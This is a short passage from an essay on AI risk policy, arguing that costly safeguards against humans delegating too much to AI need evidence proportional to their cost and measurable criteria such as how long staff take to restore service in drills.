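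Anyone can invent an alarming conditional, however. The more an action costs, the more likely the condition must be to justify it. Keeping manual crews in a few dozen control rooms is worth doing even if deep delegation there is fairly unlikely. Keeping AI out of most of the economy to prevent slow drift would be enormously expensive, so anyone proposing it needs a forecast, with evidence that people would otherwise delegate that much to AI and be unable to reverse it.

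The conditional also has to describe delegation in terms that people can check before anything fails, such as how long staff took to restore service in the last drill. Researchers can then investigate whether society could recover, and they might find that it could.
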